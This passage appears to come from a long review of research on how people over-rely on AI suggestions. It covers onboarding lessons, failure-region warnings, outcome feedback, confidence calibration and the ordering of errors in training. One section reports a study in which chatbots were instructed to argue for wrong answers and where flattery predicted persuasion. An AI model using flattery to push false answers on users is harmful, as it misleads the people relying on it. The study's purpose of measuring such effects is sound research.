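Before the lessons, users read a card that gave the AI's average accuracy and listed kinds of cases where it did unusually well or badly. In each lesson, they judged one photograph with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the region's description, the instruction, how accurate people and the AI were in that region, and a gallery of other photographs from it. At the end, they repeated any lessons in which they had misjudged the photograph.

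### Why the lessons helped in only one of two tasks

The researchers tested IntegrAI on the traffic-light task, with 50 people in each condition, and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. On the MMLU questions, people saw GPT-3.5-turbo's answer with a one-sentence explanation. During the test, some participants also saw recommendations that told them whether to use or ignore the AI on the current case and gave the region's description.

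| Share of answers correct | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With practice cases and feedback, but no descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

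On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 5.2%). People also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference, and recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and added about six seconds per question. That harm is less certain than the traffic-light gain because it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

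Mozannar and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the gap in ability between people and the AI. The two were about equally good at spotting traffic lights, so knowing which to believe could help a lot. On the exam questions, the AI was 20 points better, so following it could be the best choice even on its weaker subjects. The researchers also suspect that the AI's explanations were convincing even when its answers were wrong.

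The people without lessons had also read the card, so they already knew something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The experiments therefore show only what the lessons added to a short written summary.

Another possible reason is that the descriptions were poor. One region of exam questions covered "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which could describe almost any exam. A screenshot in the paper shows a question about what a child might inherit from his father. The AI correctly chooses a gap between the teeth over options such as a favourite colour, but the recommendation based on that description is to ignore the AI.

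But the descriptions in the traffic-light lessons were just as vague, and those lessons worked. One region covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". Seven of the ten descriptions mentioned traffic lights, even though the users' task was to decide whether the photograph contained one. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the AI's failures from these descriptions.

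The practice, feedback and galleries may have helped more than the written descriptions. People who had practice and feedback without descriptions scored 80.4%, only 2.2 points below those who had the full lessons, and the margin of error on that difference is about 3.7 points. Their practice cases also came from regions found by a different algorithm, so the descriptions weren't the only difference between the groups. The experiment supports IntegrAI's onboarding as a package, at least for traffic lights, but doesn't show that the descriptions themselves helped.

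### Warnings about some errors can hide others

Users who know they will be warned about the AI's weak spots may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the AI is right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 272 people, who used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether individuals in a Californian survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was 80% accurate.

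To find where the AI failed, the researchers labelled each case in its training data by whether the AI had got it right, and trained a decision tree on those labels. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of simple questions, so cases in the same group have several features in common. Next to each suggestion, some participants saw how often the AI was right about cases in the same group, labelled "AI accuracy for similar individuals". The researchers decided that showing the tree's questions as well would overwhelm people, so participants weren't told what made the individuals similar.

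The tree predicted whether the AI was right with only 66% accuracy. The researchers chose 40 cases for the test, and the AI got eight of them wrong. The accuracy for similar individuals was below the AI's overall 80% in four of those eight cases, which served as a warning, but above it in the other four, which was falsely reassuring. The table compares people who saw these figures with people who saw only the AI's suggestions.

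| AI's suggestion | Change in log-odds of following it | Followed, suggestion only | Followed, with accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.803 | 93% | 97% |
| Wrong, with a warning | −0.595 | 61% | 47% |
| Wrong, without a warning | +0.632 | 85% | 91% |
| All wrong suggestions | −0.193 (not significant) | 73% | 69% |

The odds of following a suggestion are the chance of following it divided by the chance of rejecting it, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. Adding 0.803 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The percentages are estimates from the study's statistical models for a 37-year-old, the average age, who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

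People accepted fewer of the AI's errors when a warning came with them but more when there was no warning, so over-reliance hardly changed overall. The clearest benefit was that people rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their average accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 79.0% for people who saw only the suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about 55. Showing the AI's confidence had similar effects.

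Whether such warnings reduce over-reliance depends on how many of the AI's errors they cover. By the estimates in the table, a warning cuts the chance of accepting an error by about 15 percentage points, and false reassurance raises it by about 6.5. If *s* is the share of errors that come with a warning, over-reliance falls only when

15 × *s* > 6.5 × (1 − *s*)

which means that *s* must be above about 30%. The one failure pattern that Stringham and colleagues found for GPT-4o covered only 11.2% of its errors. If people responded in the same way there, a warning about that pattern would slightly increase over-reliance. They might not, since having no warning is probably less reassuring than seeing a high accuracy figure.

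### Descriptions that cover most of the errors

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings that covered nearly all of an AI's errors. They had 225 online workers identify fake hotel reviews, types of land in satellite images, or species of bird. Some worked alone, some had help from a simulated AI, and some had the AI's help and also saw a description whenever a case belonged to one of two groups on which the AI did badly. For example, they might read that the AI was only 20% accurate on this type of review.

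Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was wrong on seven of the ten cases that had descriptions and on only one of the other 20. People who trusted the AI more on cases without descriptions were therefore usually right to do so.

People who had both the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. The study found no significant difference in overall accuracy between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had it without them. On satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, so there was little room for the AI to help.

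The descriptions did not always help people correct the AI. People who were told that the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker did better on those birds than people who saw only its suggestions. But warnings about reviews made no significant difference to how accurately people judged the reviews they covered. If an AI is right only 20% of the time on a question with two possible answers, choosing the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time, but people apparently didn't do this. Cabrera and colleagues think the review warnings didn't make it clear enough what to do. A warning such as "The AI is usually wrong about reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so choose the opposite answer" might have worked better.

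They also recommend that descriptions be simple, because long ones are hard to remember, and significant, meaning they cover errors that are common or have serious consequences. People who see too many warnings start to ignore them. But leaving out the rarer failures creates the problem that Behzad and colleagues found, so users should know that the list is incomplete.

### Telling people how chatbots fail

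Developers can't list every way a chatbot fails, so some researchers have tried teaching people about chatbots' limits in general. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not reduce that rate. According to a summary on the University of Warwick's website, students who had read the text rejected more of the right suggestions.

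A two-hour workshop seems to have achieved more. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught French pupils aged 13 to 15 how language models work and fail. The pupils then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer, and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they used a chatbot on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information, which made a poor answer likely.

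Pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time after using an incomplete prompt, compared with 27.9% for those who had not attended. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly higher final scores. They accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. But they also accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts, and the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds, so some of the change may have been general caution.

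The workshop may have worked better than a text because it included practice, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and the students' ages. Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils individually at random, and 27 of those who attended the workshop missed the test. The final comparison was between 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not.

Other researchers are trying to describe the failures of particular language models. *EvalTree* (2025) uses a model's benchmark results to produce a "weakness profile", a list of skills the model lacks, such as analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. Developers can choose how poor performance must be for a skill to count as a weakness. The list would help them decide what to improve, but users would also need to recognise which skills their questions required.

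The descriptions IntegrAI had written for the exam questions helped most of Stringham and colleagues' participants predict an AI's failures. The same descriptions had not raised accuracy in the earlier experiment, perhaps because a person can know that the AI is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer.

### Descriptions that are too broad, wrong or out of date

The same participants also applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. The researchers think that participants who had learned the AI did well on sociology assumed it also did well on moral scenarios. Participants also seem to have taken a warning about mathematical calculations to cover machine learning, and avoided the AI on questions it could answer.

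A description that covers more than the failure region can do harm even if users apply it exactly as written. Suppose an AI is wrong on 40 of 50 photographs of empty highways at night. A user who ignores it on those photographs avoids 40 wrong suggestions and gives up 10 right ones. If the description is shortened to "roads at night", it might cover another 150 photographs, of which the AI gets 15 wrong. The user would then avoid 55 wrong suggestions but give up 145 right ones. The error ratio falls from 4 to about 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold that Stringham and colleagues set.

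The researchers also tested how well automatic methods could describe failure patterns that were already known. A language model rated each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). IntegrAI never averaged above 3.25, and they found that descriptions rated 3 often left out important details. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common, usually did better. On GPT-3.5-turbo's failures in mathematics, it scored 4.47, compared with 2.40 for IntegrAI.

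Trainers can catch many bad descriptions by asking several people to mark which new cases fit each one, then checking the AI's accuracy on the marked cases. If people disagree about which cases fit, the wording is unclear. If they agree but the AI does well on cases that fit a supposed weakness, the description is false or too broad.

A description that passes these tests can still become false when the developer updates the AI. Stringham and colleagues found five weak skills for GPT-3.5-turbo, and at least four of them were no longer weak enough in GPT-4o to meet their threshold. Someone who had learned all five and then switched models would have kept avoiding the AI on problems it could now usually solve. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) urges developers to tell users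 about changes that should alter their expectations. Developers will also need to tell users who learned the old description that it no longer applies.

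## Telling users which suggestions were right

Users could also learn an AI's weaknesses by working with it instead of studying prepared lessons. But wrong suggestions often look much like right ones, and users may learn nothing from a wrong suggestion if they never find out it was wrong. Outcome feedback tells users the correct answer after they make a decision. The workers who learned to distrust Marvin on small circles received this feedback after every choice. The people who rated melanoma predictions did so without any feedback, and showed no sign of becoming better calibrated.

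### Chatbots that were never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback matters when the adviser is a chatbot. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

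The chatbot argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table gives the share of participants who then switched to the chatbot's answer.

| Experiment | Participant's own view on the fifth question | Feedback after each question | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
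|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was not significantly more or less persuasive than one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%). The first two experiments took place at different times, with 123 and 128 students, so something other than feedback might have differed between them. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback and found the same pattern.

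Participants without feedback still noticed some errors. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its right answers but only 48% of its wrong ones. Yet those who had just resisted several false claims were no warier on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

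Feedback did not always stop people from following an unreliable chatbot either. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the chatbot proved wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still took its answer 61% of the time. They were unsure of their own answers, with an average confidence of about 21%, and the chatbot gave an argument for its answer. In the third experiment, some participants saw a one-line hint instead of an argument. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Track record had much the same effect on hints as on arguments, but far fewer people followed the hints.

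The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. Across all the conversations, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. A good record helped the chatbot but made no significant difference for the human advisers, perhaps because they often explained even right answers badly. Participants also followed the chatbot in 83% of disagreements on the first question, before it had any record. Because people trusted the chatbot from the start, feedback mainly reduced their trust when it did badly.

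### Feedback on successes can raise over-reliance

On the last question of the third experiment, the chatbot was wrong for everybody, and the participants had been about 95% sure of the right answer. Among those who had learned that the chatbot was right four times before, 67% followed it, which was over-reliance. Only 38% of those who had talked to the same chatbot without feedback did so, so the feedback made people more likely to accept the chatbot's first error.

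With about 50 people in each of these groups, the margin of error on the 29-point gap is about 19 points. Some of the gap may also come from what people learned about their own accuracy. The researchers had picked the earlier questions so that each participant had confidently got two of the four wrong, and only those given feedback found this out.

Feedback changed how much people trusted the chatbot overall, but there is little sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, the chatbot's final answer was right for about half the participants. They accepted 76% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones (d′ of about −0.2). In the fourth experiment, they accepted 78% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones (d′ of about 0.4), but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

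People's limited ability to tell true claims from false ones seems to have come from their own knowledge. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a chatbot arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% sure of their own answer. The advantage was only about one point with people who were 50% sure, and people usually consult a chatbot because they are unsure.

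Participants in the experiments had little chance to do better because the chatbot's errors followed no visible pattern. Feedback could only show them how often the chatbot was wrong.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

An AI's stated confidence can help users tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the AI was right, learned the answer at once, and earned a cent if they had judged correctly. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time, so anyone who ignored its confidence would have scored about 50%.

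Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to one of four confidence patterns:

| Pattern | Best rule for the user | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe the AI above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

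People corrected for an overconfident or underconfident AI within 50 trials, and ended up as accurate as those whose AI had the standard pattern. They also got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the standard group, the share of right answers that people judged to be right rose from 72% to 90%, while for wrong answers that share fell from 48% to 18%. By the same calculation as before, d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2.

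The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people never learned it, meaning they got no more than 60% right over the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% failed by this standard in the other groups. On average, the people who failed ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, which was their only clue. Most of them did not keep believing the AI when it was confident.

These were favourable conditions for learning. An ideal observer using only the AI's confidence could have judged its answers correctly 97% of the time, and few real systems have confidence scores that distinguish right from wrong answers so well. Participants also had only one number to watch and never had to weigh the AI's answer against their own.

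### How one error changes a user's trust

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a short set of equations. Let *c* be the AI's stated confidence and *v* the user's estimate of the chance that it is right. Then

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Baseline trust, *b*, sets how likely the user thinks the AI is to be right when it states 50% confidence. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, is how much the user's estimate changes with the AI's stated confidence. A user with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. If *w* is negative, the user expects a confident AI to be wrong.

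The user then learns the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = *g* − *v*, and the user adjusts both quantities by a fraction of it:

new *b* = *b* + α × δ

new *w* = *w* + α × δ × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

This update rule is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists devised to explain conditioning, and the fraction α is its learning rate. The full model gives each person four learning rates, because each of the two quantities has one rate after a success and another after an error.

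Li and Steyvers estimated that people started with an average baseline trust of 0.60 and a confidence sensitivity of 0.69. Suppose a user with these values has a constant learning rate of 0.18, and the AI gives an answer with 90% confidence, which is 2.197 in log odds.

1. Before the outcome, the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.12. This corresponds to a *v* of about 89%.
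2. The AI turns out to be wrong, so δ = 0 − 0.892 = −0.892.
3. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.892 = 0.439, and confidence sensitivity to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.892 × 2.197 = 0.337.
4. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the sum is 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.18, and *v* is about 76%.

If the AI had been right, δ would have been only 0.108, and *v* would have risen to about 90%. One error lowers trust in the AI by about 13 percentage points, while one correct suggestion raises it by about one.

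This reaction can be rational even though it resembles algorithm aversion. The user already expected the AI to be right, so a success gives them little new information. About five successes at the same confidence would bring the estimate back to 89%, and an AI that is right nine times in ten when it states 90% confidence will average nine successes for each error.

The error also makes the user take low confidence less seriously, because confidence sensitivity has fallen. For an answer that the AI gives with 10% confidence, the user's estimate of the chance that it is right rises from 29% to 43%. If the confident error was a fluke, the user has become more willing to accept the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

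Li and Steyvers estimated that people learned most from the outcomes that best revealed the AI's bias. With the overconfident AI, the average learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after successes. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes. By the end, baseline trust in the overconfident AI had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9. People's estimate of the chance that its 50%-confidence answers were right had dropped from about 65% to 13%, and such answers were almost never right.

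The equations also fit what Jones and colleagues found when users got no feedback. A user who never learns *g* can't work out the prediction error, so neither *b* nor *w* changes, however many wrong answers the AI gives.

### When feedback only makes people warier

Ten cases with feedback may be too few to calibrate users' trust. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In each of two experiments, 126 people practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more without feedback.

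Participants in the first experiment got no feedback, even during practice. In the second, the researchers told participants at the outset whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, gave the correct answer after each practice photograph, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice.

| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the AI was underconfident | 29% | 76% |
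| Recognised that the AI was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Over-reliance on the overconfident AI, by the study's measure | 41% | 32% |
| Under-reliance on the overconfident AI, by the study's measure | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy gained from the overconfident AI's advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The help made people more aware of the problem but no more accurate. With the overconfident AI, they followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, much as after training A. With the underconfident AI, their reliance hardly changed. Their trust in both AIs' answers also fell, although the answers were as accurate as before. People seem to have concluded that an AI with miscalibrated confidence is also bad at recognising cities.

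It is hard to tell how much of this came from the feedback, since the help included a plain statement of the AI's fault. About a quarter of the people who read that statement still described the AI's confidence wrongly. The two experiments also recruited participants separately, which makes the comparison weaker than it would have been with random assignment.

Li and Steyvers' results may explain why ten cases had so little effect. Their participants scored only 55% to 62% over the first ten trials, even with the three easier patterns, and most of the improvement came later. The city AI's confidence also stayed within 15 points of its average, so it was probably a much weaker sign of which answers were wrong.

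### What users go by instead

When nobody tells users whether the AI was right, they look for other evidence, most readily whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict from speed-dating records whether a person would want to see their date again. The first 20 cases were ones that most people feel confident about. Three versions of an AI model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All three were right 70% of the time, because the researchers had included some cases where the confident majority was wrong.

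The three versions gave identical advice on ten further cases, which people found hard. Participants who had seen the most agreeable version switched to its answer significantly more often than those who had seen the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought it was more accurate and competent. They relied on it more both when its advice was right and when it was wrong.

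Agreement isn't always a bad guide. If a user is right on a share *u* of two-option questions, an AI is right on a share *a*, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on this share:

*u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *a*)

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate AI on 74% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on only 56%. But a user who is guessing will agree with every AI half the time. If an AI makes exactly the same mistakes as the 80%-accurate user, they will always agree, and the user will never suspect that both are wrong on a fifth of the questions. People may even prefer such an AI, since *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found that people rated decision aids whose errors resembled human ones as more accurate, useful and predictable than aids with the opposite pattern of errors.

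Jones and colleagues designed their study so that participants couldn't judge the chatbot's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. Participants had been right on exactly half of the first four questions, and the chatbot agreed with them on exactly half, however accurate it was. The questions were also unusually misleading, and 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Outside the study, a chatbot that was always wrong would contradict many things its users rightly believed, and some of them would probably notice. The finding that people learn nothing about a chatbot's accuracy without feedback may therefore be too pessimistic for subjects they know well.

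Even a single accuracy figure can stop people from judging a model by how often it agrees with them. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before the harder cases began. People relied more on the model when the figure was higher, and how often it had agreed with them no longer significantly affected their reliance.

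*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found weaker effects of agreement. In the study, 493 people predicted from court records whether defendants would be arrested again. The researchers varied how often an algorithm agreed with participants on ten hard cases. Without feedback, people relied on the algorithm somewhat more after moderate agreement than after little, but high agreement did not increase reliance further. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect.

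The type of case may explain the difference. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, and agreement with a person's guess is poor evidence that the model is accurate. A third experiment by Lu and Yin also suggests that people's confidence matters. When the model disagreed with people on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where it agreed with them.

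Users may also judge an AI on things they know and apply that judgment to things they don't. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) showed 300 people an AI that named shapes or animals. Half were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat, and the rest were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor. Participants received no feedback, but they could easily see when the AI had called a rectangle a circle.

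Participants had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting the AI's name for an unfamiliar item if the AI had correctly named the previous familiar one. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the unfamiliar names would accept about 62%. Yet participants judged those names correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. Carrying trust over from familiar items helps only if the AI's accuracy on one kind of item predicts its accuracy on the other, which may often not be the case for chatbots whose abilities vary unevenly across tasks.

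Participants in that study also believed the AI's statements about itself. After a period when it was right only 20% of the time, its accuracy returned to 80%. Just before the recovery, some participants read a message that its underlying model had been updated. They ended up trusting it about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than participants who read no message, although its accuracy was the same for both groups. Jones and colleagues found a similar weakness in conversations. Flattery was the only tactic they examined that predicted success in every analysis, but they did not assign it at random, so it may not have caused the success. Participants who rated their own expertise in a subject highly were no harder to persuade.

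### When the truth comes late or never

In most of the experiments with feedback, participants saw the correct answer within seconds. Few people get feedback that quickly at work. Jones and colleagues list financial, dietary and career advice among the cases where results come late, and historical, interpersonal and political questions among those that may never be settled. Li and Steyvers did not test delayed feedback, but expect it to make learning harder. By the time an investment fails, the investor may have forgotten what the AI recommended and how confident it was.

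A prompt result can also be poor evidence of whether advice was good. If good advice on a job application raises the chance of an interview from 10% to 15%, applicants will still be rejected 85% of the time after good advice, compared with 90% after bad advice. An applicant who blames the AI for one rejection is reacting mostly to chance, and would need to see the results of a great many applications to tell good advice from bad.

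Sometimes acting on a recommendation prevents users from learning whether it was right. Lu and Yin give the example of university admissions, where nobody can observe how a rejected student would have done. Suppose an AI recommends admitting 60 of 100 applicants, of whom 48 would do well, and rejecting the other 40, of whom 20 would also have done well. An admissions officer who follows all the advice will see 48 successes among 60 students and may conclude that the AI is right 80% of the time. Its true accuracy is 68%, and half of its recommendations to reject were wrong. More years of experience won't correct the officer's view, because the missing outcomes are always those of rejected applicants.

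### Practising on solved cases

When real outcomes take a long time to learn, users can practise on old cases whose outcomes are already known. Fogliato and colleagues had participants do this with records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006, which included whether each person was arrested again within three years. Although a judge would wait three years to learn the outcome of one such decision, participants given feedback learned 15 outcomes in one session.

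The effect of that practice lasted at least into the next 15 cases, for which nobody received feedback. People whose algorithm had seldom agreed with them made the same final prediction as the algorithm 66% of the time if they had received feedback earlier and 76% of the time if they had not. Some doubt was reasonable, because the algorithm was right about two thirds of the time on a large set of test cases, but these agreement rates can't show whether decisions improved.

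The practice also has to be long enough. Li and Steyvers' participants needed several dozen trials to learn from one very clear sign. A trainer with time for only ten cases could combine feedback with a written description of where the AI fails, so that users only have to recognise the pattern rather than discover it.

If the AI was trained on the archived cases, it will probably do better on them than on new ones, and users will come to trust it too much. The suggestions should also come from the version that people will use. An archive of admitted students, like the admissions officer's experience, contains no outcomes for applicants the university turned away.

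Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Fogliato and colleagues warn that an arrest is an imperfect sign of a new offence, and that American criminal records are highly biased. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, some predictions will count as right because of that bias. A user who practises on such cases will learn when the AI agrees with the police record, and may trust it most where both are unfair.

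## How many errors to show, and in what order

A trainer who draws practice cases from an archive also has to decide how many of the AI's suggestions should be wrong and when to show the wrong ones. Users who see too few errors won't learn where the AI fails, but those who see too many may think it much worse than it is. If the errors all come at the start, some users may never trust it again.

### Why a random sample is not enough

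Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for fractures in X-rays, and the software is wrong on 5% of images. If a trainer picks 20 past images at random, the chance that the software was right on all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of exactly one error is 38%, and of two or more, 26%. Users trained on different samples would form quite different views of the same software.

The trainer needs 59 random images for a 95% chance of including at least one error. But one error can't show users a pattern. The trainer needs about 180 images for a 95% chance of including at least five.

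Some serious errors are much rarer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the MASAI trial, in which radiologists in Sweden's breast-screening programme read mammograms with AI support. For every 1,000 women screened this way, 1.55 had a cancer that was found between screening rounds. Even if the AI and the radiologists had missed all of these cancers at screening, a trainer would need more than 1,900 randomly chosen examinations to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

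Trainers therefore have to add errors deliberately. If half the suggestions in a 20-image practice set are wrong, the user can compare ten errors with ten successes.

### How extra errors distort the lesson

Suppose metal implants often confuse the fracture software. An implant is visible in 60% of the images it gets wrong and in 10% of those it gets right. If *e* is the share of all suggestions that are wrong, the chance that a suggestion is wrong when there is an implant is

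0.6 × *e* ÷ (0.6 × *e* + 0.1 × (1 − *e*))

The answer depends heavily on *e*:

| | Practice set, half wrong | Real use, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error if there is an implant | 86% | 24% |
| Chance of an error if there is none | 31% | 2% |
| Images with implants to check for each error found | 1.2 | 4.2 |

An implant multiplies the odds of an error by six compared with the average image, from 1:1 to 6:1 in the practice set and from 1:19 to 6:19 in real use. But a user who has just seen the software fail on most practice images with implants will probably remember that it is usually wrong about such images, even though it gets most of them right in real use.

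Of 1,000 real suggestions, 125 would involve an implant, and 95 of those would be right. A user who rejected all 125 would avoid 30 errors but lose 95 correct suggestions. A user who instead rechecked those 125 images could catch up to 30 of the software's 50 errors. The lesson should therefore be to check suggestions that involve an implant rather than reject them.

A practice set can also make an AI look better than it is. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the model raised an alert in 33% of sepsis cases and 17% of other cases, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. In a practice set where half of the patients had sepsis, 66% of the alerts would be correct. Nurses who trained on that set would greatly overestimate how often an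 alert is correct.

Users therefore need to know the AI's true error rate and that it differs from the rate in the practice set. Telling them may not be enough, since people who were shown the true accuracy of Kocielnik and colleagues' email assistant still overestimated it. Trainers can also end the practice with a run of cases at the normal error rate, so that users see how rarely the warning sign leads to an error.

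### Does a run of correct suggestions make people careless?

Someone who starts work with a fairly accurate AI will usually see many correct suggestions before the first wrong one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

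| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread most mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a category.

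The experiment does not show that the ten correct suggestions caused this, because no group saw errors early. The radiologists might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often without seeing ten correct ones first, because they expected a new AI product to be accurate or because they were unsure of their own reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the readings had no clinical consequences, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

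Reichenbach and colleagues' 2010 spacecraft experiment tested the idea more directly by varying the length of the run. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed a false diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The longer run did not make them more careless, though groups of 22 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The students could also look up readings that contradicted the false diagnosis, whereas the radiologists had only their own judgement of the image.

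### Experiments that changed when errors came

In the same experiment, students who saw a false diagnosis at the start were much less likely to follow another one at the end. This suggests that trainers should show an error early, but these students had also seen one more false diagnosis than the others by the end, so the effect may not be due to timing. To separate the effect of timing from that of number, researchers would have to show every student one false diagnosis before the final one, at the start for some and halfway through for others.

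Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, kept the number of errors the same and reversed their order. They showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name that an AI had supposedly chosen, and asked them to judge for themselves whether the name was right. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people whose results they analysed had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

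Participants who had studied entomology reported much higher trust on average if they saw the correct names first. But participants rated their trust after every five photographs, so the averages would have differed even without a lasting first impression. Someone who rated their trust as the share of names that had been correct so far would have averaged about 80% if the correct names came first and 17% if they came last.

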